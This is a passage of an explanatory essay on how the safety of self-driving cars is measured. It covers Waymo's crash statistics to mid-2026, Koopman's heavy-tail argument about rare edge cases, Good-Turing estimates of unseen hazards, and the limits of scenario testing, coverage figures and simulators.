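If a death occurs during the test, the calculation needs one more input, a lower bound on the car's true fatality rate. Without that bound, all of the probability θ can fall on a fatality rate of zero in the worst case. A single death rules out a rate of zero, so the guaranteed confidence falls to zero.

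Strigini and Bev Littlewood had reached a similar conclusion about airliners in 1993. In the exchange Chambers quotes, Strigini says flying before certification gave almost no support to a claim of less than one accident per billion hours. He and Littlewood also argued that the other forms of evidence could not justify such a claim.

### The assumption that nothing changes

Both methods assume that the car and its use stay the same. Miles driven with one version of the software, in one city and one climate, can be added to later miles only if the crash rate has not changed. Strigini accepts that this assumption is usually false but defends the calculation as a best case, because a claim that fails even when every mile counts is certainly too strong. Les Chambers, a systems engineer, thinks that any change to the code or to a neural network's parameters invalidates a claim based on past operation.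 That seems too strict, since most changes probably leave most of the driving as it was, but nobody can assume that a particular update does.

The simple formulas also treat crashes as independent. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, point out that every car in a fleet has the same computer driver. A faulty update or a power cut that turns off the traffic lights could affect hundreds of cars at once. A long record without a serious crash is weak evidence against such a danger, because those miles may include very few occasions when it could have occurred.

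### Waymo's record to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. This doesn't mean that Waymo has nearly passed Kalra and Paddock's 275-million-mile test, because the miles come from many software versions and the test requires a run without a death. Waymo counts deaths under "serious injury or worse" and publishes no separate comparison for them, because it says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result.

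The record is much more informative for less severe outcomes. Waymo counts its own crashes, regardless of fault, from the reports it must file with NHTSA. It calculates the human crash rate from police-reported crashes and estimated mileage for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. It then adjusts the human rate to give more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

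| Outcome | Human crashes expected over the same distance | Waymo crashes | Reduction | 95% interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The crash counts here follow from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The Poisson intervals are calculated from those counts. They treat the human crash rate as exactly known, so they cover only chance variation in the number of Waymo crashes. The interval for serious injuries is wide because it is based on about three crashes, but even its pessimistic end is a large improvement over the human rate.

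Figures for individual cities need more care. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, where it has driven 8.6 million miles. At the local human rate of 0.22 per million miles, human drivers would average about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, with a 15% chance of having none. The zero-failure rule requires nearly 14 million miles there.

Errors in the human benchmark could matter more than chance. About 32% of injury crashes never reach the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for them. Without that correction, the 82% reduction would be about 74%. The correction uses a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that underreporting may differ between cities. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes those comparisons less favorable to Waymo. To match the police data, it also excludes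 crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, so its count would miss a crash between two other cars that swerved to avoid a stopped robotaxi.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers read descriptions of crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Because this judgement is subjective, two of the three researchers had to agree on each case. They counted 64 crashes that met this standard in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas.

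Waymo's crash rate relative to human drivers varied by city. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), it was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as police-reportable. That is plausible, since Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there, but it also shows how much the result can depend on which crashes are counted.

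IIHS still depended on mileage that Waymo supplied, and it could not calculate rates for any other company because the others don't publish enough data. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage, so it can include every company that files reports. Its results agree with Waymo's about which types of crash have fallen most, but the mix of types can't show how often a fleet crashes.

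Some critics accept the calculations but object to comparing robotaxis with the average human driver. Koopman and Widen note that this baseline includes impaired drivers and cars about 12 years old, while a robotaxi is new and full of safety equipment. A computer driver could be worse than a person in the same car and still beat the average because the car has automatic emergency braking. They call this a "risk subsidy". For Waymo, the age of the cars seems to explain little. In an insurance study that Waymo describes, covering 25 million miles, its injury claims were 92% below those of all human-driven vehicles and 90% below those of recent models. The objection about impaired drivers is harder to answer because nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive.

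There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have injured fewer people per mile than human drivers. It applies to city streets in places with little snow, and Quartz (2026) reports that the cars used only roads the company had mapped in advance. For deaths, Waymo points to a simulation of fatal human crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The simulation shows that the software can avoid deaths that people cause, but not how often it would cause deaths of a new kind, because every crash in the set began with a human mistake.

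### Why a good average can hide a new failure

A fleet with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers still had 183 of them, so a newly discovered failure mode can be dangerous even if the fleet's low average crash rate is accurate.

Suppose a new fault injures one person every 20 million miles. Waymo's injury-crash rate would rise from 0.67 to 0.72 per million miles, and the reduction would fall from 82% to 81%. Nobody could distinguish that change from random variation. Yet over 271 million miles the fault would injure about 14 people, possibly all children getting off school buses.

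Waymo says it combines software releases because smaller groups have less statistical power. That is reasonable for measuring the fleet's overall effect, but it makes a fault in the latest release even harder to see. If a new release doubled the injury-crash rate for its first 5 million miles, it would add only three or four crashes to the total of 183.

A self-driving car that illegally passes a stopped school bus may never cause a crash, because usually no child is crossing. The rule exists for the rare occasion when one is. Until a car hits someone, a low crash rate is about as likely with this fault as without it, so it is almost no evidence that the fault is absent. Traffic citations and video can reveal the fault much sooner.

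The fleet's average harm per mile helps determine whether it has been better than the driving it replaced. A newly found failure mode shows who is still at risk of harm, and perhaps how to prevent that harm.

### Should lives saved overall decide?

In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman argues that being safer than the average human driver, which engineers call a "positive risk balance", is only the first requirement. He imagines that every car in the United States becomes automated and road deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but all 10,000 are children in school-zone crosswalks, hit by speeding cars that have run a red light. He doesn't expect this to happen, but uses it to show that people reasonably care about who dies and how, as well as how many.

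Koopman uses the term "risk hot spots" for patterns of incidents with a common feature, such as flooded roads, emergency scenes or stopped school buses. He and Widen would define safety by a set of constraints meant to rule these out. A car should do no more harm overall than comparable human-driven cars, but it should also not shift risk onto an identifiable group, break road rules without good reason or have an unrepaired defect serious enough for a recall. Doing better than required on one constraint doesn't make up for failing another. Once a car meets the threshold for overall harm, Koopman says, the wish for a still better average is no reason to hold it back.

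The opposing case starts from the deaths happening now. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier quotes Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon who compares driverless cars to a medical trial that doctors stop early because the treatment works so well that withholding it would be unethical. More than 39,000 Americans died in crashes in the year before Slotkin wrote. In *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, Slotkin (2026) blames slow adoption partly on people's belief that they drive better than average. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of state highway safety offices, argues in Smart Cities Dive that consistent data over millions of miles should count for more than one viral video. On this view, a newly found fault matters for how much it adds to the total harm, and a delay that leaves people driving themselves also harms people.

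Slotkin's argument is strong for injuries but weaker for deaths, because Waymo's record does not yet show how many deaths its cars prevent. Koopman and Widen doubt that anyone can reliably predict deaths from milder crashes, since one bad software update might cause a cluster of severe crashes. The trial comparison also assumes that the treatment stays the same, but next year's software will differ from the version that produced the results.

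Koopman's thought experiment is less of a problem for Slotkin's side than it looks. Anyone who wanted to save as many lives as possible would also repair the cars that run red lights, because that would save another 10,000 lives. The two views conflict when a repair takes time and the company has to decide whether to keep its cars on the road meanwhile. On Waymo's figures, each million miles that passengers drove themselves instead would lead to about three more injury crashes. A fault that has not yet hurt anyone would therefore have to be very dangerous to justify stopping the whole fleet, although stopping it would cause fewer extra crashes if passengers took a bus or stayed at home.

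Few faults require a company to stop all driving. Keeping robotaxis away from school bus routes while the buses are running would give up a small share of the miles and their benefit, and would protect children whose risk the average doesn't reflect. A good overall record isn't a sound reason to refuse such a restriction, because it can't show whether the cars are safe around school buses.

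## Why rare failures keep appearing after a long test campaign

Test miles also reveal faults that engineers can repair. How much those repairs improve safety depends mostly on how many kinds of fault the car has.

### Koopman's two cases

In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a set of slides for a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) compares two imaginary cars. On average, each car meets one surprise per million miles, meaning an unsafe situation that its developers had not foreseen or tested. Each drives a billion test miles, which Koopman equates to about 25 round trips on every road in the world, and engineers fix whatever they find.

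Suppose two self-driving cars are each tested for a billion miles, and each meets a surprise about once per million miles. The first car can meet 100 kinds of surprise, each about once per 100 million miles. Its engineers see every kind about ten times and, with luck, fix them all. The second car can meet 100,000 kinds, each about once per 100 billion miles. Its engineers see only about 1% of the kinds, and fixing all of those makes surprises only about 1% less frequent.

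If a car meets a kind of surprise once every m miles on average, the chance that it never appears in n miles is e^(−n/m), by the arithmetic of the zero-failure rule. That chance is 0.005% for each of the 100 more common kinds and 99% for each of the 100,000 rarer kinds.

| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Miles per surprise before the test | 1 million | 1 million |
| Surprises during a billion test miles | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
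| Kinds seen at least once | almost certainly all 100 | about 995 |
| Kinds seen exactly once | almost certainly none | about 990 |
| Miles per surprise after perfect repairs | about 22 billion | 1.01 million |

Both tests cover the same distance and produce about the same number of surprises. The car with 100,000 kinds of surprise had by far the more productive test if judged by the number of faults fixed. Its developer could truthfully report 995 repairs, even though they made the car only 1% safer.

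Koopman had already warned in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* that a heavy tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by driving until the car fails and then fixing the failure. The two cars are extremes, and Koopman's *Coverage Driven Metrics (Metrics Episode 5)* (2020) gives a rule of thumb that falls between them, in which the most common 10% of edge cases cause 90% of the problems. Fixing those would make surprises ten times rarer, but progress would then slow sharply. A 90% success rate is useful in a feature that helps a human driver recover from mistakes, but a car without a driver has to handle the other 10% too.

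### Estimating what the log has missed

Engineers can't count the kinds of surprise they haven't seen. They can, however, estimate the probability that the next surprise will be of a new kind, which statisticians call the missing mass. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good worked out how to do this while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. The Good-Turing estimate is:

missing mass ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ all events seen

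This works because an event picked at random from the log is the only one of its kind exactly when engineers have seen that kind once. The fraction therefore shows how often the latest event would have been new, which is a good guide to how often the next one will be.

After Koopman's billion miles, the estimate is close to 0 for the car with 100 kinds and about 990 ÷ 1,000, or 0.99, for the car with 100,000. The estimates already differ after 100 million miles and about 100 surprises each, at roughly 0.37 and 0.999.

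*STADS* (2018) applies the same statistics to software testing, treating each kind of program behaviour as a species that a tester might discover. Dividing 1 by the estimated chance that the next test will reveal a new kind of behaviour gives the expected number of further tests before one appears. If testing has found no errors, the same estimate is also an upper limit on the chance that an undiscovered error remains in the space being searched.

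A self-driving car team could use its own bug log to estimate how often new kinds of surprise will appear, which is more useful to a release board than a count of closed bugs. Suppose two million test miles have produced 200 surprises, 50 of which are the only example of their kind. The missing mass, or the chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind, is about 50 ÷ 200, or 25%. The car has been meeting a surprise every 10,000 miles, so even if the engineers perfectly repaired every known kind, a new kind would still appear about every 40,000 miles.

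The Good-Turing estimate is rough when the log is short. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that its average squared error can be as high as about 0.61 divided by the number of events. The typical error can therefore reach about 5 or 6 percentage points with 200 events, and about 17 points with 20 events.

Fixing faults promptly can also distort the estimate. If engineers repair each kind of fault as soon as it appears, it never appears again, so the log contains each kind only once and the estimate is 100% even for the car with 100 kinds. To avoid this, the team has to keep counting how often the car meets situations it has already learned to handle, or replay new drives through the old software.

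Koopman suggests tracking how often new kinds of failure appear, which works even when engineers repair faults during testing. For the car with 100 kinds, the gap between new kinds would grow from 1 million miles to 2.7 million after the first 100 million miles of testing, and to about 150 million after 500 million, while for the car with 100,000 kinds it would hardly change. Koopman cautions that a million miles without a new kind doesn't mean the team has found them all. By the zero-failure rule, such a run is still consistent, at 95% confidence, with new kinds appearing as often as every 330,000 miles, approximately.

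Like the mileage formulas, the Good-Turing estimate assumes that events are independent and that conditions stay the same. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation*, give reasons to doubt this. Floods and wildfires affect many cars at once, Halloween brings out many pedestrians in unusual costumes, and clock changes affect the whole fleet at the same time. If 40 cars meet the same flood, the example log grows to 240 events and the estimate falls from 25% to 21%, although nobody has learned anything about other hazards. Moving to a new place can also make the old log irrelevant. Koopman describes a test car that misjudged the distance to kangaroos in Australia because its software assumed that an animal's feet are on the ground.

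The hardest problem is deciding what counts as one kind. A team that sorts events into ten broad kinds, such as "school buses", will have many examples of each and an estimate near zero. If it records the exact street, weather and light, every event becomes unique and the estimate rises to 100%. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows this effect in data from wearable motion sensors. Describing one data set by activity alone gave 14 states. Adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement gave 78, and a larger share of the data fell into states with few examples. With a still finer description, about 95% of the data was in states with fewer than five examples.

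Two failures in a bug log should count as the same kind if one repair would prevent both. Engineers may not know whether it would until they have tried the repair, so they should calculate the estimate twice, once with broad categories of failure and once with narrow ones. If the two estimates are far apart, the log isn't yet good evidence that testing is nearly complete.

### The same hazard in a test and in a fleet

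A hazard too rare to show up in testing can be routine for a large fleet. In this illustration, the fleet drives 600,000 miles a day, and each row describes one hazard the cars meet at random. The 20-million-mile column matches Waymo's total in 2020.

| Average miles between encounters | Chance of appearing in 1 million test miles | Chance in 20 million test miles | Average time between encounters in the fleet |
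|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 63% | almost 100% | 40 hours |
| 10 million | 9.5% | 86% | 17 days |
| 100 million | 1% | 18% | 5.5 months |
| 1 billion | 0.1% | 2% | 4.6 years |

A hazard that occurs once per 10 million miles would probably not appear in a million-mile test, but the fleet would then meet it about every 17 days. If there were 20 such hazards, the test would reveal about two of them, and the fleet would meet one of the other 18 roughly once a day. The software would be no worse than during testing, but the public would see new failures in the news much more often.

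A fleet this size also helps engineers, because it completes Koopman's billion miles in under five years. If there are only 100 kinds of surprise, the company will have found nearly all of them by then. If there are 100,000, the fleet will still be meeting a surprise every day or two and will be about as dangerous as it was at the start.

### What counts as an edge case

Engineers usually call the situations that cause these surprises "edge cases". Koopman, Kane and Black defined an edge case as a rare situation that needs specific design work before the car can handle it safely. They distinguished it from a corner case, a combination of normal conditions such as an icy road, a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian. A corner case is also an edge case only if it is rare and the combination creates a new difficulty for the system.

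In the 2026 essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman no longer requires an edge case to be rare. He now counts anything that is missing from the training data or under-represented in it, however ordinary it looks to a person.

The training data may have a gap in the middle. Software trained on dry roads and rainy ones may have no examples of a road that is still damp after the rain has stopped, and might treat it as completely dry or completely wet. A situation may also be an outlier, such as a frozen or flooded road, far from anything in the data. Or it may fit the ordinary pattern of traffic but be too rare to have turned up. Koopman compares this to studying a million Powerball tickets, which almost certainly include no grand prize winner, although the grand prize matters most. Severe crashes are similarly rare and important.

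The most troublesome edge cases are new combinations of familiar things. Suppose a person has a hand on a pole with a stop sign at the top. People, poles and stop signs will all be in the training data, but the right action depends on whether the pole is fixed in the ground. If it is, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and drive on. If the person is a construction worker holding the pole, the car should stop and wait until the worker turns the sign round to "slow".

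There could be so many kinds of surprise because the features of a street scene can combine in many ways. If a scene has ten relevant features and each can take four forms, there are more than a million possible scenes. Most of them don't call for different driving, however, so this doesn't prove that there are a huge number of hazards.

Under the 2026 definition, a situation can be an edge case for one car and routine for another. *OpenLongTail* (2026), which converts ordinary driving videos into training data, found that the Waymo data it added largely lacked scenes of workers or police officers directing traffic, while NVIDIA's data covered such rare cases much better. A driving model trained only on that Waymo data would have had little chance to learn hand signals, however common they are near roadworks.

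Under this definition, companies can't use "edge case" as an excuse. Tech Brew (2026) says that many robotaxi mishaps, such as Waymo's trouble with school buses, aren't edge cases because the situations are fairly common. Koopman would count them as edge cases if the training had covered them poorly, and would hold the company responsible either way. But he also writes that any mistake not caused by an equipment defect is, by definition, the result of an edge case. That makes it circular to say that edge cases cause these failures, so the failures can't show how many kinds of edge case there are.

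### Is the tail of driving hazards really heavy?

Koopman's argument is conditional. His 2018 slides put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution", and his 2026 essay still presents the heavy tail as expected rather than measured. The available data support parts of the idea.

Difficult driving scenes are rare. For *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched 6.39 million miles of Waymo's driving logs for such scenes, including construction zones, debris, animals and vehicles cutting in. Their automatic filter selected 6,888 miles, or 0.1%, and human reviewers kept about 30% of that, leaving 0.03% of the total. The researchers sorted the scenes into 11 broad clusters, two of which were "others" and a hand-picked set. These figures measure how rarely a car meets the kinds of difficult scene Waymo knew how to look for, but not how many kinds of hazard those scenes contain.

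Extreme behaviour on the road is more common than a bell curve predicts. In *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict how a vehicle would accelerate and measured how far real vehicles departed from its predictions. They used data on human and automated driving from the United States, Europe and China. On average, departures of more than five standard deviations were about 71,000 times as common as a bell curve predicts. A power law, whose tail shrinks much more slowly, gave a frequency close to the observed one.

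That ratio probably exaggerates the effect. It implies that about 4% of departures were beyond five standard deviations, which is the mathematical maximum for any distribution, so the model's estimate of the normal spread was probably too low. More importantly, the heavy tail is in the size of events. Very hard braking can be a single kind of hazard however hard it gets, so we can't tell from this finding whether Koopman's 100 or his 100,000 is closer to the truth.

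The phrase "long tail" adds to the confusion because researchers often use it for anything less common than plain daytime driving. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) compiles 1,000 "long-tail" scenarios by comparison with an older data set in which 88% of scenes are in daylight. Night driving therefore counts as long-tail, as do overtaking and changing lanes. Doing well on such scenes is useful evidence that a car can handle the less common parts of normal driving, but little evidence that it can handle surprises that occur once per 100 billion miles.

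People who build self-driving cars describe a heavy tail of rare situations. Ed Olson, chief executive of the self-driving company May Mobility, told Tech Brew that trying to collect every edge case is like a game of Pokémon and "doesn't work very well", because new situations keep coming. Laura Major, who heads the robotaxi company Motional, said that less than 1% of the data its fleet collects is helpful. In January 2026, Elon Musk wrote that safe unsupervised driving would take roughly 10 billion miles of training data because reality has a "super long tail of complexity", according to CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026). When Tesla's cars passed that distance, Carscoops reported no sign that an unsupervised version was close, in *Musk Said 10 Billion Miles Would Crack 'Safe Unsupervised' FSD*.

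This testimony is consistent with a heavy tail but is weak evidence for one. Olson's company sells an alternative to collecting edge cases, and Tesla's delay could have other causes, such as its choice of sensors. Better evidence would be a count of how often each kind of surprise occurred in a large fleet, which none of these sources gives. An operator with a well-kept log could calculate its missing mass and publish the figure without revealing any individual fault.

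### Does one repair remove many kinds?

Koopman's calculation assumes that each repair removes only one kind of surprise. That is a reasonable assumption for hand-written rules, but a driving model that learns from examples might generalise. Training it to stop for a worker with a hand-held stop sign might also teach it to obey a police officer's raised palm.

Generalisation would change the result enormously. Take the car with 100,000 kinds of surprise and suppose that they come in groups, so that repairing one member of a group repairs the rest:

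| Kinds that one repair removes | Reduction in surprises after a billion test miles and all repairs | Miles per surprise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.01 million |
| 10 | 10% | 1.1 million |
| 100 | 63% | 2.7 million |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | about 22 billion |

If each repair removed 1,000 kinds of failure, the car would be as easy to fix as the one with only 100. If each repair removed ten, the engineers would still have nearly all of the work left. So the dispute is about how many other kinds of failure a repair also fixes, as well as how many odd situations the world contains.

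Olson thinks the solution is reasoning. A 16-year-old fresh from driving lessons has seen very little traffic but can work out what to do in a new situation, and Olson argues that a car able to reason about how people behave would need far less data. This is plausible, and it challenges the heavy tail argument.

There is good evidence that broad training reduces many failures at once. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues trained a series of Waymo models on up to 447,000 hours of human driving and tested them in simulated traffic. A model failed a scenario if it crashed, or if it made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Failures fell steadily as the models were trained with more computing power, although nobody had repaired them one by one. However, the fitted curve flattened towards a value above zero, and the total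 doesn't show whether the rarest kinds of failure fell as fast as the common ones.

*Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) tested generalisation more directly. It set aside two types of scenario, an obstacle on a highway and a wait before a turn, and filtered the test scenes so that they did not overlap with other types. Models trained on more data planned better paths in these scenarios, apparently by combining skills from similar situations. The test compared planned paths with recorded ones, so it did not show how the model would cope with the consequences of its own mistakes. According to *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), Zheng and colleagues found in 2024 that adding rare scenarios to the training data helped more than adding randomly chosen ones, which suggests that common driving is a poor substitute for rare situations.

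Adding training data can also bring diminishing returns. In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained NVIDIA models on between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving. They estimated that improving the accuracy of the predicted path by a further 1% would take about 4,000 more hours, and that 5% would take about 273,000. In two simulated highway scenarios, the distance a car drove before leaving the road levelled off at about one kilometre once the model had trained on 256 hours of data. These were small models that saw only the current camera images, and a larger one reached the same path accuracy with 63% less data, so the exact figures are a poor guide to a modern robotaxi. But the results show that a model can keep getting better at predicting a human's path without getting better at staying on the road.

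Those experiments concern general training, but a company that has just found a dangerous fault needs a targeted repair. There is much weaker evidence that such repairs improve driving in other situations. In *LaWanle* (2026), researchers trained a driving model to recover after something pushed it off course. The repair worked on that problem, and one version succeeded in 21 of 27 cases. Most of the model's apparent improvement at turning on a separate benchmark disappeared when the researchers compared it with a model given the same amount of extra training without the new data. The new data had mainly taught the model to recover from being pushed off course.

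In *Aligning Multi-Trajectory Supervision with Policy Optimization for VLA Driving* (2026), another round of targeted training repaired 93 failures in a fixed set of hard scenes, including collisions and departures from the drivable area. It also made the model fail in 20 scenes that it had previously handled.

Reasoning models may have a related problem. Developers often start with a general model trained on images and text, hoping to use its common sense, and then train it further on driving. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) finds that this further training can erase some of the model's general knowledge and make it worse in unusual situations, even causing it to overlook obstacles. The title of *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* indicates that a model may also give a sensible explanation and then not drive accordingly.

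Koopman thinks retraining is unlikely to solve the heavy tail in the foreseeable future, and notes that training aimed at one edge case may not fix even that one. He suspects that end-to-end learning, in which a single model turns sensor data into driving, makes bad driving behavior hard to remove, but admits that the cause is uncertain. He says the industry currently relies on remote assistants for situations the software hasn't learned to handle.

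The experiments show that broad training carries over to situations a model hasn't seen, so it would be wrong to treat every edge case as a separate bug. But they don't show a single repair removing hundreds of other kinds of edge case, which is what the car with 100,000 kinds would need. A developer who claims such a benefit should compare the repaired model with one that had just as much extra training but never saw the repair data, as *LaWanle* did.

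## How test suites and simulators stop finding new faults

Developers can stage a rare situation in a simulator instead of waiting for it to happen on the road. They can repeat it thousands of times at little cost and with no risk to anyone. But people choose what goes into the simulator, and engineers then fix the car until it passes.

### From a traffic situation to a test result

Scenario-based testing starts with a list of situations. For *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), Song, Gao and colleagues interviewed testing experts at nine companies in six countries. The companies take scenarios from regulations, expert knowledge, recorded driving and software that generates new ones. Recorded driving contains few dangerous moments, and experts can list only the situations they think of.

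*Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) describes using a language model to turn NHTSA's records of automated-vehicle crashes into simulated scenarios, which exposed failures in a navigation system within a limit of 20 tests. Records of human crashes, however, leave out situations that people handle well but where a self-driving car might fail, as Koopman, Kane and Black point out in *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* (2019).

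Engineers then have to make each situation precise. "A car cuts in" becomes parameters with ranges, such as a gap of 5 to 50 metres, and then a single case that a simulator can run, such as a gap of 12 metres. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) did this for Mcity, the University of Michigan's test facility. They reduced a cut-in to the gap and the difference in speed, and measured both in 11,701 real cut-ins. They graded each combination by how hard the car would have to brake, compared with how hard people brake in practice. After dropping the trivial and impossible combinations, they had 46 test cases, with the largest share from the difficult end.

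Engineers also have to define what counts as a pass. Liu and colleagues ran each case three times, because both the car and the test system vary between runs, and counted a collision in any run as a failure. Waymo compares its system with a model of an attentive human driver, and engineers set how strict the test is by choosing the model's response time, according to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022). A slower response makes the test easier to pass, so an outsider needs to know the response time to interpret the result.

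A self-driving car can pass a test by luck. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that merges onto a main road while another approaches at the same constant speed. If they can collide only within 5 metres of the merge point, they will miss each other whenever their starting distances from it differ by more than 10 metres. If a tester picked both distances at random between 0 and 100 metres, a car that never reacted to other traffic would pass 81% of the tests. Li and colleagues would therefore count only tests in which the car has to change its speed to succeed.

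The last step is to combine the results into a claim about the road. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, give the calculation:

failure rate in ordinary driving = sum, over all scenario types, of (share of driving × failure rate within that type)

Suppose 97% of a car's encounters involve following another vehicle, 2% are cut-ins and 1% are pedestrians stepping out, and the car fails in 0.001%, 1% and 5% of them respectively. It then fails in about 0.07% of all encounters, or one in 1,400. A test suite with equal numbers of each type would show a failure rate of 2%, nearly 30 times too high. A suite with too many easy tests would show a rate that is too low. The calculation also omits any type of encounter that nobody listed, which amounts to assuming that it never happens.

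### What a coverage figure counts

Developers often report how many of the possible scenarios their tests have covered. If a scenario has ten factors, such as the weather, the light and the speed of the nearest car, and each factor can take five values, there are 5^10, or 9,765,625, combinations. Even a suite of 10,000 distinct scenarios covers only about 0.1% of them.

A common shortcut is to cover every pair of values instead. Each test includes 45 pairs, so a few dozen well-chosen tests can cover all 1,125. The table shows the most that 40 tests could cover.

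| Values that occur together | Combinations that exist | Largest share that 40 tests can cover |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 1,125 | 100% |
| Three | 15,000 | 32% |
| Four | 131,250 | 6.4% |
| All ten | 9,765,625 | 0.0004% |

A team could truthfully report 100% pairwise coverage after testing less than a third of the three-way combinations of conditions. If the car fails only when a low sun, a wet road and a child in dark clothes occur together, the team's tests will probably miss the fault.

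The number of values for each factor is also arbitrary. Tests at gaps of 10, 20 and 30 metres don't show what happens at 14. If the engineers had divided each factor into ten values instead of five, the same 10,000 scenarios would cover one millionth of the combinations.

A low coverage percentage doesn't necessarily mean the testing is poor, because many combinations either never occur or call for the same driving as others. Ten thousand scenarios could represent most of what a car meets, but the percentage doesn't show whether they do. Zhao and colleagues point out that even complete coverage by some criterion leaves the probability of a crash unknown.

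Coverage also relies on the car behaving consistently, so that passing one test is evidence that it would pass similar ones. Li and colleagues checked this in simulation on eight openly available driving systems. Five of them failed easier versions of tests they had passed, for instance with the other car farther away. In the scenario types where this happened, it affected 1.7% to 7.3% of cases.

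Seven of the eight also braked inconsistently. When a system called Apollo started braking at 62 mph, it needed 26 metres more to stop than it did after slowing to 62 mph from 67. Another, LMDrive, merged ahead of a car 35 metres away but waited when the testers added a second car behind the first, which should have made no difference.

Commercial cars may well be more consistent than these systems. But a developer who tests only the hardest version of each scenario should check that the easier versions are safe too.

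### The pesticide paradox

A test suite finds fewer new faults the more engineers use it. The software-testing author Boris Beizer called this the "pesticide paradox" in 1990, because a pesticide kills the insects it works on and leaves the others. Koopman, Kane and Black apply the idea to self-driving cars. Once engineers have debugged a car until it passes, the suite can find no more bugs in it, but the car may still have bugs that appear in situations only slightly different from the tested ones.

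Suppose a new car has 100 dangerous faults, and its test suite can trigger 60 of them. The suite might find 40 in the first month, 15 in the second, five in the third and none after that. Fixing those 60 makes the car much safer. But the suite would then pass whether or not the other 40 existed, so its later passes are not evidence about them.

Developers try to find new cases for the suite through road testing. When a test car fails, engineers fix the fault, add the situation to the suite and send the car out again. Koopman and his co-authors compare this cycle to "fly-fix-fly" in aviation, which they think works best on a system that was already nearly perfect. They also criticize how failures are counted, because if each one stops counting as soon as somebody says it is fixed, no number of failures can count against the car.

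A sounder check is to hold some scenarios back from the engineers who tune the software. If the car fails ten out of 200 held-out scenarios, 5% is a fair estimate of its failure rate on scenarios of that kind. Suppose the engineers then study and repair those ten failures, and the car passes all 200 on a second run. If the scenarios were new, that result would put the failure rate below 1.5% with 95% confidence. Because the engineers have already used them to repair the software, it shows only that the ten repairs worked, and the car might still fail nearly 5% of new scenarios.

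A test set can become less reliable even if nobody looks at the individual failures. If managers score 20 versions of the software on it and release the best, they are using it for tuning. If all 20 versions had a true failure rate of 5% and failed in unrelated scenarios, the best would typically fail about five of 200 scenarios, or 2.5%, by luck alone.

The team then needs a new set, and Koopman and his co-authors agree that checking a repair takes additional scenarios. Producing them is expensive, and tempting to skip just before a release. New scenarios from the same source will also lack whatever the old ones lacked. If the recordings come from a city without trams, holding some of them back will not test the car on trams.

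### What a simulator leaves out

Even a new scenario tests the car only against what the simulator reproduces. Song and colleagues' interviewees had particular trouble simulating sensors, because shadows, reflections and surface materials are difficult or costly to reproduce. A simulator that gives the planning software a correct list of nearby objects may be good enough for testing lane changes, but it can't show whether the cameras would have detected a motorcycle in the next lane.

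Simulating other road users is a separate problem. If engineers replay a recorded drive and the new software brakes earlier than the old software did, the recorded car behind will keep its recorded speed and hit the test car. Engineers can replace the recording with a simulated driver who reacts, but then the result is reliable only if real drivers react the same way.

The driving software may also differ. One interviewee said a model can behave differently after engineers convert it to run on the vehicle's more limited computer.

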